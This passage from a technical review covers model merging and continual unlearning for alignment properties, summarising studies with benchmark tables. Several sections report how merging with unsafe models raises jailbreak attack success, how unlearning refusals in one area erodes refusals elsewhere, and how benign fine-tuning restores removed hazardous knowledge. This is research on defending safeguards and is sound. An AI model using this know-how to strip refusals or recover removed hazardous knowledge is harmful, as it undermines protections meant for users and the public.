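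The argument is approximate. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient term is not zero and a second task vector may happen to lower the loss. A lower training loss also does not guarantee a better score on an honesty benchmark.

### Weight disentanglement

Task vectors would combine cleanly if each affected only its own inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. A model has this property if its output splits into separate parts, one for each task vector, and each part is zero outside that task's inputs. On an input $x$ from task A, the second vector then makes no difference:

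$$f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_A\tau_A + \lambda_B\tau_B) = f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_A\tau_A).$$

To measure departures from this ideal, they compare the model with both vectors to the model with one:

$$\xi(\lambda_A, \lambda_B) = \sum_{t \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t}\left[\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_t\tau_t),\; f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_A\tau_A + \lambda_B\tau_B)\big)\right].$$

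$D_t$ is the set of inputs for task $t$. For the image classifiers they studied, the distance is 1 if the two models choose different classes and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore how often adding the other vector changes a prediction on each task, summed over the tasks. They calculated it over a grid of strengths because two vectors may combine well at 0.5 but badly at 1.

In a single linear layer with both changes, the output for an activation $h$ is $Wh + \Delta_A h + \Delta_B h$. If $\Delta_B h$ is zero for every activation that task A produces, B doesn't change the layer's output on task A. A plain steering vector can't leave task A's activations unchanged while changing others, because it adds the same vector to every activation.

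Alignment properties fit the definition of disentanglement less well than image datasets do, because their inputs overlap. When a user confidently states a false medical belief and asks for agreement, the prompt is relevant to both honesty and sycophancy, so both task vectors should affect the answer. A disentanglement error on such a prompt could mean that adding the second vector made the answer either worse or better.

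### TIES merging and conflicting signs

Many merging methods try to reduce interference by editing the task vectors before adding them. The best known is TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023. It deletes the smallest entries of each vector, chooses a sign for every weight, and averages only the entries that have that sign.

Take two task vectors with three entries each, and delete the smallest entry of each.

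| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Task vector B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum, which sets the sign | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| TIES result | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.1 |

For the first two weights, TIES keeps the one large entry at full size, whereas averaging shrinks it. For the third, the negative entry is larger in magnitude, so TIES discards A's 0.4 and keeps B's −0.6. The TIES result is about twice as long as the average (1.35 against 0.66) and roughly as long as the plain sum (1.32), so some of the difference between TIES and averaging comes from the overall size of the merged change.

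Opposite signs need not mean that two behaviours conflict. If the loss hardly depends on the third weight, a disagreement there does little harm. Near A's minimum, the curvature formula gives the same harm for $\tau_B$ and $-\tau_B$ because it squares the step. For example, if A's best value for the third weight is 0.4, B's entry of −0.6 takes a plain sum to −0.2, and an entry of +0.6 would take it to 1.0, which is also 0.6 away from the best value.

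Choosing a sign can hurt the task whose sign is rejected more than plain averaging would. In the example, suppose that each task vector ends at a minimum of its own task's loss and that every weight has a curvature of 1. Plain averaging then raises each loss by 0.29, while TIES raises B's loss by 0.25 and A's by 0.91. Real curvatures are far from equal, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that TIES resolves a sign conflict in favour of the larger entry, whether or not that entry matters more for behaviour.

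### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with training one model on mixed data. They used DPO to train five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Three versions each targeted one goal (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness), one targeted helpfulness and honesty, and one targeted helpfulness and harmlessness. They merged the five versions of each model in 13 ways. For comparison, they trained single models on all the data, using three methods of choosing the mixture. The best of these methods, Hummer, filters out conflicting preference data.

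Helpfulness is an average over eight benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, coding and conversation. Honesty is the percentage of 500 answers in which GPT-4 found no hallucination. Harmlessness is the average of the percentage of safe answers to harmful prompts and the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model does not refuse. The table lists these two percentages separately for Llama 3.

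| Llama 3 version | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Helpfulness only | 59.6 | 55.0 | 89.8 | 42.1 |
| Honesty only | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Harmlessness only | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Mixed data (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Merged: plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
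| Merged: TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| Merged: RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

Yang and colleagues propose RESM, which uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's weight change into a sum of simple components. It keeps the largest components and makes those from different models perpendicular before adding them. It also reweights each model's contribution and varies the number of components it keeps from layer to layer.

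Yang and colleagues summarise each model by its average relative gain on the three properties. By that measure, RESM gained 15.0%, the best mixed-data model 10.2% and plain averaging 7.4%. Most of RESM's advantage comes from refusing fewer harmless prompts, which is a real improvement, but its rate of safe answers fell slightly below the original model's. If harmlessness were measured by safe answers alone, the average gains would be about 3.0% for RESM, 2.5% for mixed data and 3.3% for plain averaging. The honesty scores are also noisy. Each is based on 500 answers and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the 2.6-point gap between RESM and mixed data.

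On Mistral, training for honesty alone raised the honesty score from 62.2 to 65.2, but all 13 merged models and all three models trained on mixed data scored below the original. The loss is probably a side effect of one of the five models that were merged, rather than an interaction between them. The model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored only 50.6 on honesty. The five models averaged 59.3, and the plain merge scored slightly higher, at 60.6.

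These experiments also test whether resolving sign conflicts helps. Three of the merging methods come in versions with and without the TIES sign rule, and TIES can be compared with plain task arithmetic, although it also trims small entries. Across the eight comparisons on the two models, the version with the sign rule was less honest in all eight, gave fewer safe answers in seven, and answered more harmless prompts in seven. The model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together broadly shares these traits. The sign rule would produce this pattern if that model's task vector had the largest entries, because those entries would then determine most of the signs. The overall gain improved in six of the eight comparisons because it rises when a model answers more prompts.

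### Preference vectors

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including effects of the training text unrelated to the intended property. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, try to cancel those effects by training two opposed models. One learns to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair, and the other learns from the same pairs with the labels swapped. The difference between their weights is the preference vector:

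$$\phi_{\mathrm{help}} = \theta_{\mathrm{help}+} - \theta_{\mathrm{help}-}, \qquad \theta = \theta_0 + \eta_1\phi_{\mathrm{help}} + \eta_2\phi_{\mathrm{harmless}}.$$

This is the same contrast that produces steering vectors, applied to weights instead of activations. The user can change the strengths $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ without retraining.

The table compares the merged model with jointly trained ones, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. Reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on open-ended scales, where higher is better. GPT-4o estimated what share of 817 ordinary questions each model refused.

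| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors, merged | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Joint DPO, safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% |
| Joint DPO with a combined ranking (BFPO) | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% |
| Joint reinforcement learning (Safe-RLHF) | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |

The merged model beat both joint DPO models on the two target properties but gave a few more refusals. Safe-RLHF, which optimises for helpfulness under a limit on harmfulness, was safer but refused ordinary questions twice as often.

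Larger weight changes, as well as lower interference, could also explain the advantage over joint DPO. The changes in the two opposed models had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. If the changes are equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either. Preference vectors therefore push the weights further than ordinary DPO training does. When Liang and colleagues merged only the two positive task vectors, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness, which still beat joint DPO but by much less.

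The refusal column is an important check on the reward scores. Building the preference vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO raised both scores, to 2.47 and 5.93. A team that looked only at those scores would have chosen this version, even though the model refused 70% of ordinary questions.

They also stacked up to four vectors on Llama-3.2-3B, adding one for honesty (admitting the limits of the model's knowledge) and one for emotionally supporting people who seek counselling.

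| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The last four rows cover every combination of the support and honesty vectors, with the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors already in place, so they show how the two interact. The interaction is +0.27 on honesty (−0.07 + 1.86 − 0.35 − 1.17) and +0.29 on support, both small and slightly favourable. The honesty score still fell from 0.35 to −0.07 when the support vector was added, because that vector lowers honesty by 0.69 without the honesty vector. Most of the loss between these two properties is therefore a side effect of adding a single vector, rather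 than an interaction between the two.

The two vectors did, however, interfere on helpfulness, which neither targeted. The honesty vector raised helpfulness by 0.88 without the support vector and lowered it by 0.03 with it, an interaction of −0.91. A test that measured only support and honesty would have missed this. These scores come from single runs, and the smaller differences may be noise.

### Merging safe models with unsafe ones

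Public model libraries contain many specialised models whose makers paid little attention to safety. Hammoud and colleagues warned in 2024 that merging such a model with a safe one can pass its faults to the merged model. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from merging the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a coding model. Attacks from the HarmBench test set succeeded 21.5% of the time against the instruct model and 61.3% of the time against the coding model. They succeeded against the merged model 38.0% of the time with task arithmetic and 45.0% with TIES, both close to the midpoint between the two parents' rates.

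LED-Merging tries to keep such changes apart in three steps.

1. For each task, score every weight by the size of the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss on sample questions, in both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. Select the weights with high scores in both models.
3. Remove any weight selected for more than one task, and add only the remaining changes.

Weights removed in the third step return to their values in the base model, so neither task's change survives there.

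The table shows the results for pairs made of an instruct model and a mathematics model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: GSM8K | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 21.5 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics model | 42.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
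| TIES | 35.8 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 16.0 | 50.3 |

LED-Merging was the safest method in both families, but it lost most of the gain in mathematics. Its Mistral merge solved barely more GSM8K problems than the instruct model. Adding the method's third step lowered the share of problems this merge solved from 72.9% to 50.3% and the attack success rate from 63.0% to 16.0%. Ma and colleagues did not train a model on mixed data, so it is unclear whether the improvement in safety required this loss in mathematics.

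Reduced interference does not fully explain the Mistral result, because neither parent was safe and the merge had no safe behaviour to preserve. Yet the merge resisted attacks far better than both parents. The method may have selected weights that matter for refusal better than the instruct model's own training did. The merged model may also have become less able to give usable harmful answers. Ma and colleagues found that some other merges looked safe only because they no longer followed instructions, so they excluded those merges' safety scores.

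Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, consider a milder case, in which harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They train one LoRA correction on a task and another on safe answers to harmful prompts. For each layer, they take the difference between the instruct model's weights and the base model's as a guide to the safe direction, project the task correction onto it, and calculate the cosine between the correction and its projection. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, they blend the two corrections, giving the task 60–90% of the weight. Other layers keep the task correction unchanged. (The instruct model differs from the base model in much more than safety, and whether safety has a weight subspace of its own is a separate question.)

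| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answers | Qwen2 7B: GSM8K | Qwen2 7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 11.3 | 58.4 | 18.2 |
| Mathematics only | 78.2 | 28.3 | 70.1 | 25.3 |
| Safety only | – | 6.3 | – | 6.8 |
| Mixed data | 77.4 | 12.5 | 72.7 | 13.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 72.9 | 8.2 |

Unlike LED-Merging, SafeMERGE kept the whole gain in mathematics. Across four models and two tasks, it had higher task scores than mixed-data training in all eight cases, though by at most about a point. It also gave fewer harmful answers in seven cases and tied in the other. However, the researchers tuned SafeMERGE's threshold and blend for each model, and they capped the mixed training at 2,500 safety examples even though harmful answers were still becoming rarer as they added more. Mixed-data training might close part of the gap with similar tuning.

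Subtracting a weight change to remove one behaviour can remove an unrelated skill too. Djuhera and colleagues also trained a model to give harmful answers and subtracted half of its LoRA weight change from a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned for mathematics. Harmful answers fell only from 22.1% to 18.3%, while the GSM8K score dropped from 77.0 to 56.3, close to the original model's 54.6.

TIES also did badly in these tests. Using it instead of a weighted average to combine the corrections lowered task scores to near the original model's level in seven of eight cases. Qwen2.5 scored 56.7 on GSM8K with TIES and 78.4 with the weighted average. Two of the TIES scores match the subtraction results for the same model and task to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, but the other cases show the same decline.

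### Predicting whether models will merge

A team with dozens of fine-tuned models would like to know which ones will merge well before testing every combination. Distance is the simplest candidate. For a single loss $L$ whose curvature never exceeds $M$ in size, Song and Zheng give the bound

$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{M}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2.$$

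Doubling the distance between two models makes the guarantee four times weaker. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and $M$ is rarely known for a large model. The bound is also of little use for a property that only one of the models has, because the other may start with a high loss on it.

Distance also doesn't measure the direction of a weight change. In a variant of SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity to choose which layers to blend. Llama 3.1's GSM8K score fell to 42.1, far below even the original model's score, and 17.4% of its answers to harmful prompts were still harmful.

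The loss barrier is a more direct measure. It is the highest loss on the straight line between the two models' weights, minus the larger of the two models' own losses. Ma and colleagues' Llama merges suggest a large barrier on mathematics. Both parents solved about 80% of the GSM8K problems, but every merge with a reported score solved between 50% and 60%. Both parents had the skill, so the problem lies in combining these particular weights. But measuring a barrier means building and scoring intermediate models, which is nearly as much work as testing the merge itself.

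Overlap between task vectors can be measured without test questions. Liang and colleagues found cosines of 0.34 to 0.40 between their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, and suggest that this partial agreement is why the two combined with little conflict. They also calculated subspace task interference, a score for how much the main components of several weight changes overlap. It was 0.41 for two vectors, 1.08 and 1.16 for the two groups of three, and 2.33 for four. The score per pair stays at about 0.4, because the number of pairs also grows from one to three to six, but Liang and colleagues interpret the rising total as growing interference. The score also doesn't predict which properties will suffer, since it was nearly the same for both groups of three, yet adding the support vector lowered helpfulness and adding the honesty vector raised it.

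Ma and colleagues found that many of the individual weights most important for safety in Llama 3 were also among the most important for mathematics or coding, especially in the attention modules. This overlap could indicate a risk of conflict, but it may also occur because some weights matter for almost everything a model does. Measuring the overlap between two unrelated skills that merge well would help distinguish these explanations.

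### Adding to weights or to activations

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, compared adding weight changes with activation steering. Like Liang and colleagues, they fine-tuned two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours and subtracted one copy's weight change from the other's. For sycophancy and deliberately induced misalignment, adding or subtracting this difference often controlled behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than activation steering did, before general abilities began to suffer. It also partly reversed the sycophancy and loss of refusals caused by task-specific fine-tuning, while keeping the gains on the task.

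One plausible reason is that the push $\Delta h$ from a weight change depends on the activation $h$, so training can make it strong on relevant prompts and weak on others, much as the gates in MAT-Steer do for steering vectors. However, the comparison concerns one behaviour at a time, so it does not show that several weight changes interfere less than several steering vectors.

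## Removing knowledge in successive rounds

Developers rarely remove all unwanted knowledge from a model at once. In March a person may ask a company to delete their data, in June a publisher may object to a memorised novel, and in September a safety team may find hazardous knowledge. A later round of removal can damage the model's general abilities, restore knowledge that an earlier round removed, or erase related material more thoroughly than intended.

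Most experiments on successive unlearning remove the same kind of material in every round, such as invented authors, Harry Potter books or batches of news articles, so they give only indirect evidence about combining interventions that target different alignment properties. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that removing the influence of particular data is a different problem from removing knowledge or a behaviour, and that the two need different measures of success. The same method may also not suit both knowledge and behaviour. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a variant of RMU worked well on dangerous knowledge but poorly on toxicity.

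### Conflicting gradients

Let $L_1$ be the loss for the first unlearning request, with lower values meaning more thorough forgetting, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the losses for requests 1 and 2. A training step of size $\eta$ on request 2 moves the weights by $-\eta g_2$. For a small step, the loss on request 1 becomes

$$L_1(\theta - \eta g_2) \approx L_1(\theta) - \eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

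Suppose $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so the step raises $L_1$ by $0.6\eta$ and partly undoes the first request. If the dot product were positive, the step would lower $L_1$ further and erase more of the first request's material than the developer had chosen to erase.

Gradient projection avoids both outcomes by removing the part of $g_2$ that lies along $g_1$. A step along the remaining vector, $(0, 0.8)$, doesn't change $L_1$ to first order, but it reduces the loss for request 2 by only $0.64\eta$ instead of $1.0\eta$. In general, a projected step keeps a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the progress, where $c$ is the cosine between the gradients. Projection therefore loses little progress when two requests are nearly unrelated and much more when they overlap heavily.

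A similar conflict arises within a single request, because forgetting one text and retaining another can pull the weights in opposite directions. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a remedy that normalises the two gradients before combining them. If $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the retained and forgotten texts, the training program steps against

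$$\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} - \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}.$$

To first order, this makes the model better at predicting the retained text and worse at predicting the forgotten text, unless the two gradients point the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses projection to protect retained knowledge, but still reports a trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability.

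Projecting against $g_1$ is harder in practice than in the example. The gradient changes as the weights move, and the developer may have had to delete the data needed to recalculate it. A round of unlearning also takes many steps, so small second-order effects can add up.

### Why later requests can cost more

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two ways in which successive unlearning requests damage a model. In accumulative decline, every request reduces the model's general ability, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, earlier requests make later ones more damaging, because the model has already partly forgotten the later material but the developer still unlearns it at full strength.

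They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors that a model first learns through fine-tuning. They removed five groups of four authors in turn, using negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates weaken as the unwanted text becomes less probable. By the time they reached a later group, the model already gave that group's answers much lower probabilities than at the start. They then unlearned each group separately from the original model, matching the amount of forgetting. General ability fell less in these separate runs than in the corresponding rounds of the sequence.

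The table shows general ability (an average of several scores, from 0 to 1) for Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters. The original model scored 0.52.

| Method | Request 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| NPO with retained text | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Subtracting task vectors | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
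| ALKN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With NPO, the fifth request reduced general ability three times as much as the first. ALKN, the researchers' own method, also subtracts task vectors, but it sets easier training targets for partly forgotten text, steers each request's changes toward different weights, and uses a lower learning rate on weights that earlier requests changed. Removing the easier targets lowered the final score from 0.45 to 0.34, the largest drop from removing any one component.

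Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a version of cascading degradation for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. Suppose two datasets contain matching pairs of similar examples with the same labels, and gradient ascent runs for $T$ steps on the second dataset. Then the weight changes satisfy

$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{after the first}}\|_{X^\top X} > \|\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}\|_{X^\top X} + TC\sqrt{n},$$

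where $n$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a positive constant. The norm measures how far a weight change moves the model's outputs on the data. The reason is simple. Gradient ascent pushes down an example's output at a rate proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. If earlier unlearning has lowered $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5, the push starts out five times as strong.

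The proposition assumes a fixed number of steps, so a developer could avoid much of this problem by stopping once the material is sufficiently forgotten. The fixed number of steps cannot fully explain the TOFU result, because the researchers matched the amount of forgetting. But the later rounds also started from a damaged model, which may have been more fragile. Unlearning unrelated material first, while causing the same damage to general ability, would show how much the similarity between requests matters.

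### Keeping updates away from earlier requests

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, introduce Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which protects earlier requests without storing their data or gradients. In a linear layer with input $x$, the gradient for one token has the form $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

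$$(\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)(x_1 \cdot x_2),$$

which is zero whenever the inputs are perpendicular. COP exploits this in three steps.

1. After each request, run the model on the forgotten text and record the inputs to every layer.
2. Summarise these inputs by their main directions, up to 256 per layer, and add them to the directions saved from earlier requests.
3. During the next request, replace each layer's gradient $G$ with $G(I - P)$, where $P$ projects onto the saved directions.

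The layer's weight change then has no effect on any input that lies within the saved directions. This is the condition under which one task vector leaves another task's outputs unchanged in a linear layer. COP also projects the gradient for retained text, since training on that text could bring back removed material.

If the saved directions cover every layer's inputs for an example, and every trainable weight belongs to a projected linear layer, training on later requests leaves the model's output on that example exactly unchanged, however large the steps. The experiments only approximate these conditions, because they discard some directions, leave some trainable parameters unprojected, and use an optimiser that alters the update after projection.

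Belieni and colleagues removed knowledge of ten TOFU authors in five requests, with and without COP. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B after the last request. ROUGE measures how closely answers about all the removed authors match the original text. Before unlearning, general ability was 0.599 and ROUGE was 0.83.

| Unlearning method | General ability | With COP | ROUGE | With COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
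| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Gradient ascent and SimNPO, a version of NPO that does not need a reference model, give the clearest comparisons of results with and without COP. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, and both methods scored almost the same with and without it at that point. The "I don't know" versions already differed (0.562 without COP and 0.499 with it), so part of their later gap may come from separately tuned settings.

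These results contain little sign that later requests restored earlier material. The ROUGE scores cover every request so far, and under most methods they fell as requests accumulated. The main problem was excessive damage. The model trained to say "I don't know" probably began to give that answer to almost everything. It could still predict about half the tokens of the removed answers when given the preceding tokens, so it seems to have kept much of the knowledge.

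Protection also reduces the number of directions that later requests can change. The layers of the 1B model that read the residual stream have 2,048 inputs, so eight requests that each used the full allowance of 256 directions would leave none for a ninth. Belieni and colleagues tested five requests with a single random seed, on models of at most 3 billion parameters.

ALKN did badly in the same experiment, reducing the 1B model's general ability to 0.004. Wuerkaixi and colleagues, who developed ALKN, reported 0.45 on a different model with a slightly different score. The gap suggests that tuning matters a lot, so comparing one method with and without a component is more reliable than ranking competing methods.

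### Longer sequences

Deployed models may face far more than five requests. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 on models as large as Qwen3-14B. Their requests mix personal information, copyrighted text and "harmful" content, all written by GPT-4o. The harmful items are rumours and similar text rather than weapons knowledge. A single score covers all three kinds, so the results do not show whether removing one kind affects another.

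Their method, FIT, processes each request in three steps. It first discards passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the loss. It then uses the size of the loss gradient at the input embeddings to estimate how much the model relies on the text, and chooses a gentler unlearning method when that reliance is high. Finally, it switches off one layer at a time to measure each layer's effect on the loss, and updates only the quarter of layers with the largest effect.

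The scores for forgetting and retention compare the model with a reference model that never learned the removed text. They equal 1 for a perfect match and fall when the model forgets too little or too much. After 300 removal requests, FIT scored 0.73 for forgetting and 0.71 for retention on Llama-3-8B, and its MMLU accuracy was 65.6%, against 66.0% for the reference model. Gradient ascent scored zero on both, and its MMLU accuracy was at chance level.

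Removing FIT's components one at a time helps show what causes the damage. The two scores fell to 0.14 and 0.07 without the choice of unlearning method, but only to 0.66 and 0.63 without the filter for repeated material. Overlap between requests therefore seems to have mattered less in this test than the choice of unlearning method for each request. Damage did not always accumulate. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained text scored almost zero after 60 requests but about 0.5 after 300.

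Another approach is to push the model's activations for text it should forget away from those for text it should retain. Tang and Khanna (2026) did this in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* by adding a contrastive term to the loss. They removed four batches of news articles from Llama-2-7B in sequence, using the MUSE-News benchmark. A forgetting score of 1 means the model has forgotten as much as one retrained without the articles.

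| Score after each request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, with contrastive term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, with contrastive term | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

From the first request to the fourth, retained knowledge fell by 37.1% with SimNPO alone and by 3.0% with the contrastive term. But forgetting weakened over successive requests with the contrastive term, so the model may have kept more partly because it was forgetting less. The final combined scores for forgetting and retention were similar, at 0.460 without the term and 0.489 with it. With the contrastive term reduced to 30% of its strength, retained knowledge collapsed to 0.061, far below the score without the term. Each setting had only one chain, so it is hard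 to tell whether this collapse reflects a real threshold or an unstable run.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids conflicts between weight updates by leaving the weights unchanged. For each removal request, a language model writes short refusal rules, and the system consults the most relevant ones when a user asks a question. After successive requests covering hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, the filter for Qwen3-14B refused at least 94% of the test questions in each area and 3.3% of MMLU questions. The order of the requests does not affect the set of rules. Interference is still possible in principle, because the system uses only the rules closest to a question and a new rule could displace an older one. The hazardous knowledge also stays in the weights, so the method does not protect a model that anyone can download and run without the filter.

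### How unrelated training brings knowledge back

Later training can restore removed knowledge even when the training data contains none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) took models that had unlearned answers from TOFU and fine-tuned them on harmless text that resembled those answers in either topic or sentence structure. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of training on similarly structured sentences brought the removed keywords back, while many steps on the related topic restored nothing.

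Structure could matter because sentences built the same way may produce similar inputs $x$ to many linear layers. The dot product of those inputs is then large, so an update for one sentence has a large effect on the other. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a related pattern when removing single facts from Llama-3.2-1B. Unlearning a fact disrupted distant facts less, by around 8%, and transferred strongly to another language only when that language used similar words.

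Older work on neural networks showed that training on unrelated associations can restore forgotten ones. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) identifies settings in which this happens within a single round of fine-tuning. Learning new facts initially causes a shared shift in the activations, which hides the old facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, normalisation removes the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. The old facts stayed in the weights throughout, and the same may be true after deliberate unlearning.

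Choosing a later alignment training set on a different subject may therefore not be enough to protect earlier unlearning. Honesty training and questions about pathogens, for example, can share a chat format and sentence patterns.

### Unlearning and other alignment properties

Published tests that remove hazardous knowledge and then train the same model for honesty or refusal seem to be missing. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) trained unlearned models on 250 million tokens and measured how much of the removal survived:

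$$\text{kept share} = \frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after training}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after unlearning}}},$$

where $W$ is accuracy on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. By this measure, LoRA editing after gradient difference, in the experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, kept only one-eighth of the removal (0.04 out of 0.32). In the fine-tuning tests too, a low score straight after unlearning did not guarantee a low score later, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the removal.

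REX, the method proposed there, uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. REX moves the hazardous knowledge into particular experts and deletes them before delivery, along with anything later training has added to them. After fine-tuning, the REX model's accuracy on hazardous biology was 19.5 to 33.2 points below that of the best competing method. This approach might also keep honesty or refusal training from undoing the removal, provided the router still sends hazardous material to the experts marked for deletion.

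Researchers sometimes test truthfulness after unlearning, usually as one of several abilities. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses TruthfulQA as one of its tests after removing cybersecurity knowledge. Tang and Khanna report TruthfulQA scores of 43.9% with SimNPO and 44.9% with their contrastive term, a difference well within the margin of error. Both models had already unlearned the TOFU authors, so the comparison does not show whether unlearning changed truthfulness. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that removing harmful knowledge can create new vulnerabilities, and it lists damage to existing protections among the things to test.

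The side effects are clearer when the target of unlearning is a behaviour. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to unlearn refusals in one area and measured refusals in others. The table shows refusal rates in per cent for Mistral 7B.

| Version | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Medical and legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 45.8 |
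| Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 64.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 39.6 |
| Safety refusals unlearned | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 16.7 |
| Safety refusals unlearned, others retained | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 26.0 |

Unlearning safety refusals lowered refusals about cybersecurity by 57 points, about as much as it lowered refusals about safety itself, while the MMLU score fell by only about a point. In the last version, the researchers also trained on examples of refusals from the other areas, which fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but only partly restored the rest. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same general pattern.

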